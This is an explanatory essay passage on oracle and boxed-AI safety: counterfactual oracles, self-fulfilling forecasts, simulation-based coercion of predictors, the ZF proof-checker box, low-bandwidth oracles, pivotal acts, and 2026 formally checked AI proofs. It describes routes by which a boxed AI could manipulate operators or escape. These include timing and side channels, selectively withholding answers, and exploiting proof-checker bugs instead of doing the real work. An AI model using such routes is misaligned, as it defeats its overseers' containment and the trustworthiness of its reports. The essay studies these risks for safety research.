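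The 0.10 forecast happens to stay true after people read it, but forecasts are not guaranteed to do so. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6, and the only published forecast that would have come true for that company is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

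*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks already knows that they will read the answer. How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want to use the prediction to prevent what it describes, so they need to know what would happen without the warning. An investor who wants to know next year's profit needs an answer that accounts for the effects of being read.

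The design also limits what people can ask. A question must be specific enough for the automated system to judge the answer without human help, and that system must resist manipulation. "Will this medical treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if someone tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. After an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would anticipate this and predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

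Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow this last rule, since people who want an answer will rephrase the question and try again. They also consider rival companies, such as OpenAI and DeepMind, each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle calculates its forecast as if that forecast will be hidden and people will read the other's. Two such oracles could both forecast 0.98 for the bank, because each calculation would include a run started by the other's forecast. Neither oracle gains by causing the run, but a pair of 0.98 forecasts is as stable as a pair of 0.10 forecasts.

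Jobst Heitzig's set-valued proposal lets the oracle's answers influence the world but tries to remove its choice of which answer to give. The oracle reports a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. The set starts with the chance of the event if the oracle gives no answer. The rule then adds the chance that would result if people read that first number, and keeps adding the results of every answer the set would allow until nothing new appears. If the bank's chance of failure is 0.10 when the oracle stays silent and remains 0.10 when it publishes that number, the procedure stops at once with 0.10. Heitzig assumes, however, that the oracle has an estimate of what would follow from each possible answer, and an oracle with hidden aims could falsify those estimates.

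### What training leaves open

The counterfactual design specifies a reward, but a trained network may learn something else that earns the same reward in training. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records, which contain no cases where its own predictions affected the outcome. One network might learn to predict what will happen given its forecast, and another to predict what would happen if it made no forecast. They would score identically in training and differ only after people began to act on their answers. A myopic oracle and one that plans across many questions could also score the same on these records. The safest oracle would ignore every effect of its predictions, and Rubi and Johannes say that nobody knows how to make training produce one. Training with real erasures would help, but it would be slow and expensive.

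*Joint Scoring Rules* adds that steering could also arise without anyone intending it, if a model searches through possible predictions and chooses the one with the highest expected score. The paper proposes to prevent this with zero-sum competition between predictors. Each can gain only what another loses, so none benefits from making the world easier for all of them to predict.

One reason to expect better behaviour is that reporting an honest estimate is simpler than maximising a score. Both require estimating the probabilities, but maximising the score also requires further calculation that never improves it in training. Rubi and Johannes imagine an event whose probability would be 80% if the forecast were 80%, and 30% if the forecast were 30%. A score-maximiser picks 80%, because its expected squared error is 0.16, against 0.21 for 30%. An honest reporter has no preference between the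 two and must choose some other way. They also expect self-fulfilling forecasts to predict outcomes that look good to the people who hear them, since somebody who learns that an action will end badly usually doesn't take it. The exception is bad news that each person gains by acting on, such as a forecast of falling share prices or a bank run.

Steering is more likely if developers reward a system for how its published answers turn out, because influence then pays directly.

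### Simulation by distant superintelligences

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how outside influence could also make a predictor's answers go wrong. A superintelligence far away could run many simulations of AIs like ours. An AI that could not tell itself apart from the simulated ones might conclude that it was probably one of them. Its best prediction of what it would see next would then be whatever the simulators had chosen to show it.

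No signal has to cross space, because the harm comes from the local AI's own reasoning about what distant minds would do. The entry expects the attack to work if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about what causes its sensory data.
- It believes that distant superintelligences care about what happens here and use "logical" decision theories, under which they would choose as though their choices controlled the AI's model of them.
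- Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings in a way that others can exploit.

*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with a story about an honest oracle. (The Solomonoff prior is an idealised prediction method that favours simple explanations.) Humanity asks whether its president will, in ten years, approve of having gone to war with an alien neighbour or of having given in to its demands. War would ordinarily be the better choice. But the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, that most simulators would have values closer to the aliens', and that they would therefore show it a satisfied president only if it recommended surrender. So it recommends surrender. Hiding the forecast would not obviously help, because simulators could decide the outcome of hidden forecasts too.

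All this is highly speculative, since it rests on guesses about minds that nobody has observed. According to the post itself, it probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term. Christiano, whom Arbital credits with noticing the problem as a security issue, told Yudkowsky in the comments that he sympathised with researchers who found it a distraction. He thought an AI that kept wrongly predicting that it was in a simulation ought to learn from its mistakes, perhaps after the hundredth. Yudkowsky answered that the belief might not be a mistake, because simulating an early AI would take few enough resources for a superintelligence to really do it. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first AIs so that they don't think about aliens at all, since no known task requires an AI with limited orders to think about them.

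### Whether mistakes about people are catastrophic

In his longer argument with Yudkowsky on Arbital's Task AGI page, Christiano set the simulation worry aside and returned to his "pseudo-genie", an AI that predicts its users' orders instead of waiting for them. He claimed that a pseudo-genie modelled on a safe genie could fail catastrophically only if a prediction was inaccurate or the original genie would have failed anyway.

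He also thought that most inaccurate predictions would do little harm. People fear catastrophes in which an AI intelligently pursues alien goals, but an AI that misjudges its user will usually do something slightly unwanted for a while. An AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of human values to predict that users will not order their own deaths. If he is right, an oracle that misjudges its readers should mostly give confusing or unhelpful answers.

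Yudkowsky (2015) replied that the claim about the pseudo-genie seemed true "so long as nothing goes wrong". A person who had not lived through the last 99 simulated exchanges might answer the next one differently from somebody who had. Small errors could also add up. Suppose a human would make some important remark at least once in a hundred rounds. The best guess for any single round is that the human won't make it, but a simulation that leaves it out of all hundred could end in disaster.

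He also argued that an error might be reasonable from the AI's point of view and still be terrible for people. If an AI has learned that nine barrels contain red balls, it will sensibly guess that the tenth does too, but a human who can see white balls in the tenth will think the guess absurd. A catastrophe might also happen without any prediction error. An AI searching for plans that its user would approve could correctly predict that the user would approve a particular plan, when the approval would be a mistake and the plan would kill the user.

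Christiano accepted part of this. He agreed that something might go wrong if an AI optimised its plans so that people would not object to them, but he said that such optimisation should never happen in his design. The bank example supports both men, since the oracle predicted the depositors perfectly and did harm because it chose its forecast for the reaction it would get. Christiano reasonably expects a mistake to be minor where nothing selects for it, though Yudkowsky's point about a hundred rounds is a fair warning about letting such mistakes accumulate.

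Yudkowsky and Christiano did not settle the matter. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano did not quite share his sense that building a superhuman AI is something like building a space shuttle, where one cold O-ring (a rubber seal) can destroy everything. Christiano thought that most of their practical disagreements had more to do with their different approaches to research than with how optimistic each of them was.

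## Whether an oracle can be both safe and useful

If an oracle's answers are dangerous because they influence people, its builders can restrict the answers it can give. Yudkowsky's third argument is that each restriction also removes some of the reasons to build the oracle.

The argument comes from the unfinished dialogue about the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, in which Alice proposes restrictions and Bob looks for holes in them. Bob first argues that a genie that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from the next superintelligence, at least for a while. If an oracle were only 0.01% safer than that genie, or 99.9% as hard to build, the gain would not justify losing the protection. An oracle that wrote out the code for a genie would be just as useful as the genie, but no easier to build safely. Alice therefore needs restrictions that make the oracle much safer but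 still let it do something worthwhile.

### From a sealed machine to a single bit

Alice first puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and one radio link for its answers, so that it can't physically act on the world even if its goals are wrong. People lose whatever a genie would have done for them directly, but they can still ask for a cure or a reactor design and do the work themselves. Bob objects that the currents in the computer's transistors affect the radio waves leaving the chamber. Alice responds by running the AI inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware, which makes stray signals much harder to exploit and the AI only slightly less useful.

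In the rough notes that follow the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Bob point out that the AI can still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Alice proposes not telling the AI about humans. That would rule out most questions about medicine or politics, and Bob thinks the AI could deduce a great deal from its own code anyway.

Alice then limits each answer to a few bits. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 options, which is too little information for a persuasive speech or a hidden program, but also too little for a molecule's design, a blueprint or an explanation. Bob points out that an AI could send about ten more bits by choosing in which of 1,000 seconds to reply, so Alice would control the timing too.

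When Bob asks what anyone could do with so little information, Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. A single bit could matter enormously, because people would do the rest of the work. But nobody could check the answer, and an AI with bad goals could name the policy more likely to lead to a hostile AI. Alice replies that the AI cannot coordinate with AIs that do not exist yet. Bob insists that it can, and mentions a proof that the notes do not supply. His objection doesn't really need the proof. An AI that cares at all about the future has a reason to prefer one policy over the other, so it could still answer dishonestly, even though a short answer leaves it no room to persuade anyone.

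Alice's last design does not rely on the AI's honesty. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI writes a proof of it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, which are enough to derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A simple program checks the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but adds that the machine is now useless.

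### Why "proved" can be trusted and silence cannot

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so checking it takes no judgement. A correct checker accepts only valid proofs, however clever or hostile the AI that wrote them, so people need to trust the checker and the axioms but not the AI.

People learn almost nothing from a 0. The theorem may be false, it may be true but unprovable from these axioms, or the AI may have failed to find a proof. The AI may also have found a proof and withheld it, as Arbital's *Safe but useless* points out. Asking for a proof of the negation helps only if the result is a 1. A hostile AI therefore keeps a little influence, because it can decide which provable theorems people learn about.

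Alice's machine is just an extremely good searcher for proofs, and better engineering could not turn every 0 into a reliable "no". *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, a LessWrong post, explains that a box that could always determine whether a statement was provable could also determine whether any given computer program would ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

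A commenter on the ZF entry suggests comparing it to a SAT (satisfiability) solver, which most people would find more familiar. The solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The question "does this theorem have a proof shorter than a million characters?" can be written this way if the variables spell out a candidate proof. Someone defends the original example in a reply, saying that readers can more easily imagine using a theorem without its proof than using the knowledge that a puzzle has a solution.

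The next comment shows how to recover the solution as well. The user asks whether any solution begins with 1, then whether any begins with 0, and continues through the variables. For a formula with 1,000 variables, about 2,000 questions would be enough. This makes the box far more useful, since the solution could be a circuit or a program that meets some specification. It also makes the box more dangerous, because if several solutions exist, an AI that sometimes withholds a "yes" can steer people to the one it prefers.

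### Scissors, clay and pivotal acts

Arbital illustrates "safe but useless" with a pair of scissors. Safety scissors sharp enough to cut paper can still do some damage. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safer, but then they no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but that only helps if somebody can name something very useful that people can do by cutting clay. The provability oracle is like the wrapped scissors, and the entry's ideal model of a perfectly safe and useless agent is a rock. Arbital's *Boxed AI* says the central difficulty of boxing is finding a channel that cannot be used to manipulate the operators but carries information important enough to be "pivotal".

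Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers were using the term for events that settle a win or make one much more likely. The definition is deliberately strict because people who find that their project matters less than they thought are tempted to argue that it is still relevant somehow. Alice does this when she says that her box would advance mathematics, which might help with AI safety, since a great many other things would do the same.

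The entry's contrasting example is a genie that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which gives them more than a year of thinking time every hour. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be racing everybody else. The entry also imagines dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. A red ace stands for a superintelligence that is good for humanity, and a black ace for one that is not. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% is pivotal, while one that raises it from 50% to 51% is "highly desirable" but not pivotal. The entry lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis among the events that are not pivotal.

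Bob's verdict of "useless" is right only if nothing but decisive uses count. He has a point, because a cure for cancer would leave people as exposed as before to the next AI. But the strict definition is meant for deciding what to work on first, and smaller contributions can fall outside it and still be worth something. Forty improvements of one percentage point each would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 90%. The entry acknowledges that it deals in kinds of event because nobody can put solid numbers on their effects, but that is a poor reason to count the small ones as zero. Some alignment researchers also object that the term draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages heroic plans, when complex systems usually become safer in more ordinary ways.

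The comparison with a genie also has a gap. If nobody knows how to build a genie safely, the real alternative to a modest oracle may be no superintelligence at all, or an unsafe one. Arbital has shown that a boxed theorem prover would probably not end the danger by itself, but not that it would be useless. Arbital also says that MIRI would make the ZF oracle a high priority if a reader thought of a decisive use for it.

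### Choosing from a fixed list

Besides the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody reads the answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a "low-bandwidth" oracle. They assume the oracle's overriding goal is to escape, and that at least one possible message would get it released. The builders write a list of answers they are confident would not lead to its release, and the oracle can choose only from that list. To allow more general answers, the builders can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

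Suppose L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. At the end of the week, the oracle receives

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the one it picked. With 11 companies, the best choice earns 1, the sixth best earns 0.5 and the worst earns nothing. The same approach can handle vaguer questions. To find out which research project deserves money, people could fund the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its own choice turned out.

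Having an oracle choose among 1,024 project proposals preserves more of its usefulness than Alice's proof checker does. The choice conveys ten bits, but people wrote all the proposals, so the oracle cannot add a design of its own.

The oracle's reward must depend only on the current question, or the oracle might give a series of harmless answers that become dangerous in combination. Using two oracles creates the same risk. If the builders trust messages of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, they could ask each oracle for half, but the combined answer could be unsafe even if each half is safe. Splitting the answer is safe only if they can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second oracle.

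People read an oracle's answers, so if it names a share, the share's price can rise. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle replies.

Alice's two policies would fit on such a list. An oracle that cared only about its reward for the current question would have no motive to help a future AI. But Bob worried that the builders had got the goal wrong, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle maximises the reward they specify. It would also take far too long to find out which policy had got the world out of danger. The design works better for choices that people can judge fairly soon, such as which of a hundred drug candidates to test first.

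### Looking for a theorem worth proving

In his 2021 conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that if an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this "would immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research" (quoted in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 LessWrong post). He added that he would not know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

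He did think it might be much easier to build than other powerful AIs. In his example, aliens offer a well-behaved superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. A fairly shallow system might find such a proof by memorising a vast number of patterns in proofs and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do.

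The 2022 post proposes using a "Math AI" to make a great deal of money in fields such as finance and materials science. The money would pay for an international intelligence agency that watches for dangerous AI research, and the AI would help the agency by breaking codes and finding unknown security flaws. The agency would then build support for a ban.

A commenter replied that this was two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The commenter argued that plenty of clever people are already working on the first, and that a billionaire could pay for the second without waiting for a Math AI. The author agreed and admitted having thought much less about how to stop the research. Alice's box couldn't provide everything the plan needs, because a spy agency that learns only that a security flaw exists still has to find it.

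### The proofs of November 2026

Alice's example of a theorem to ask about was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on his website that he had found a proof with the company's AI model Claude (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how an expert guided the model through months of repeated work. Alpöge published no ordinary paper, only 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. His attempt at a readable version had passed 250,000 pages (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

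The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they checked:

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
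- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

For now, people have roughly what Alice's box would have given them, a reliable "yes" to a question they chose in advance. This supports Bob's view of the Riemann hypothesis, because knowing that the hypothesis is true doesn't help anyone work out how to make an AI safe. But the proof also contains new ideas that mathematicians expect to spend years extracting, and Alice's design would have destroyed those ideas.

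Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a number computed from an n × n grid of numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in n. Anthropic's proof gives a lower bound of exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω hides a constant factor, and OpenAI's has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Zhang Jiaxin reports in *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) that both came with formal proofs, and that an internal research version of Claude wrote Anthropic's paper and the Lean code.

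None of this tests whether the box is safe. The proofs came from general-purpose models whose entire output was handed over, and a 17-million-line file is a very wide channel. As a precaution, the Lean community ran its checks on an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere. The proofs also do not show whether Yudkowsky's shallow theorem prover is possible.

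They did draw attention to the checker, which the rest of Alice's design depends on. An AI searching for anything that makes the checker output 1 might find a bug in the checker before it finds a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether agents would exploit them to avoid doing the real work. He had not seen an agent try this without being asked. In response, he wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is sound. It was among the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

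Con-leche also suggests a better answer to Bob than the Riemann hypothesis. A theorem can show that software has some property, for instance that an operating system never lets one program read another's memory. Engineers could rely on that result without understanding the proof. It would make computers harder for a hostile AI to break into, which would be useful, though not a pivotal act.

Some people hope to go further and prove that an AI system is itself safe. The obstacle is writing down what to prove. It is easy to specify a program that picks good actions when given a correct description of which actions are good, but producing that description is nearly all the difficulty. Sceptics therefore expect that anyone who could state the theorem would already have solved most of the problem. The results available in 2026 are narrower. Breitner's proof covers a checker, and the theorem from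 Bengio's team covers a perfectly honest predictor, which real training can only approximate.

### The pressure to remove the restrictions

A working box protects people only if developers use it, and Gwern gives two reasons to expect that most won't. The first is speed. If a human check takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall pace. As the AI improves, the check accounts for more of the delay, and the person doing it becomes less able to spot the AI's mistakes. In chess, human-computer teams once beat computers alone, but by about 2007 victories increasingly came from exploiting errors by the opposing human.

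Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. It can also do anything a tool can by not acting, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool. *Tools want to become agents*, another LessWrong post, adds that a planning tool asked for the best use of its owner's resources may recommend itself, since it is one of those resources.

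These are good reasons to expect agents to win in the market. They matter less for a task like checking a theorem, where a slow answer is still valuable and the AI doesn't need to act on anything outside the box.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue more bluntly that developers won't box their AIs and that boxing wouldn't work if they did. They make this case in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say laboratories are doing all they can to connect their models to the internet, because an AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web makes more money. One of their examples is Apple Intelligence, a consumer assistant with access to its owner's messages, photos and calendar. A companion page, *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, adds that laboratories are trying to make AIs more agentic because users want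 it. If one company did keep its AI tightly boxed, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a more reckless competitor would end up in control.

Their second point is that a boxed AI that can talk to only one person can still act on the world through her if she follows its instructions to build technology she doesn't understand, even if it never deceives her. This is a strong objection to asking a superintelligence for inventions. It applies much less to someone who learns only that a theorem she chose has a valid proof, because she has no instructions to follow.
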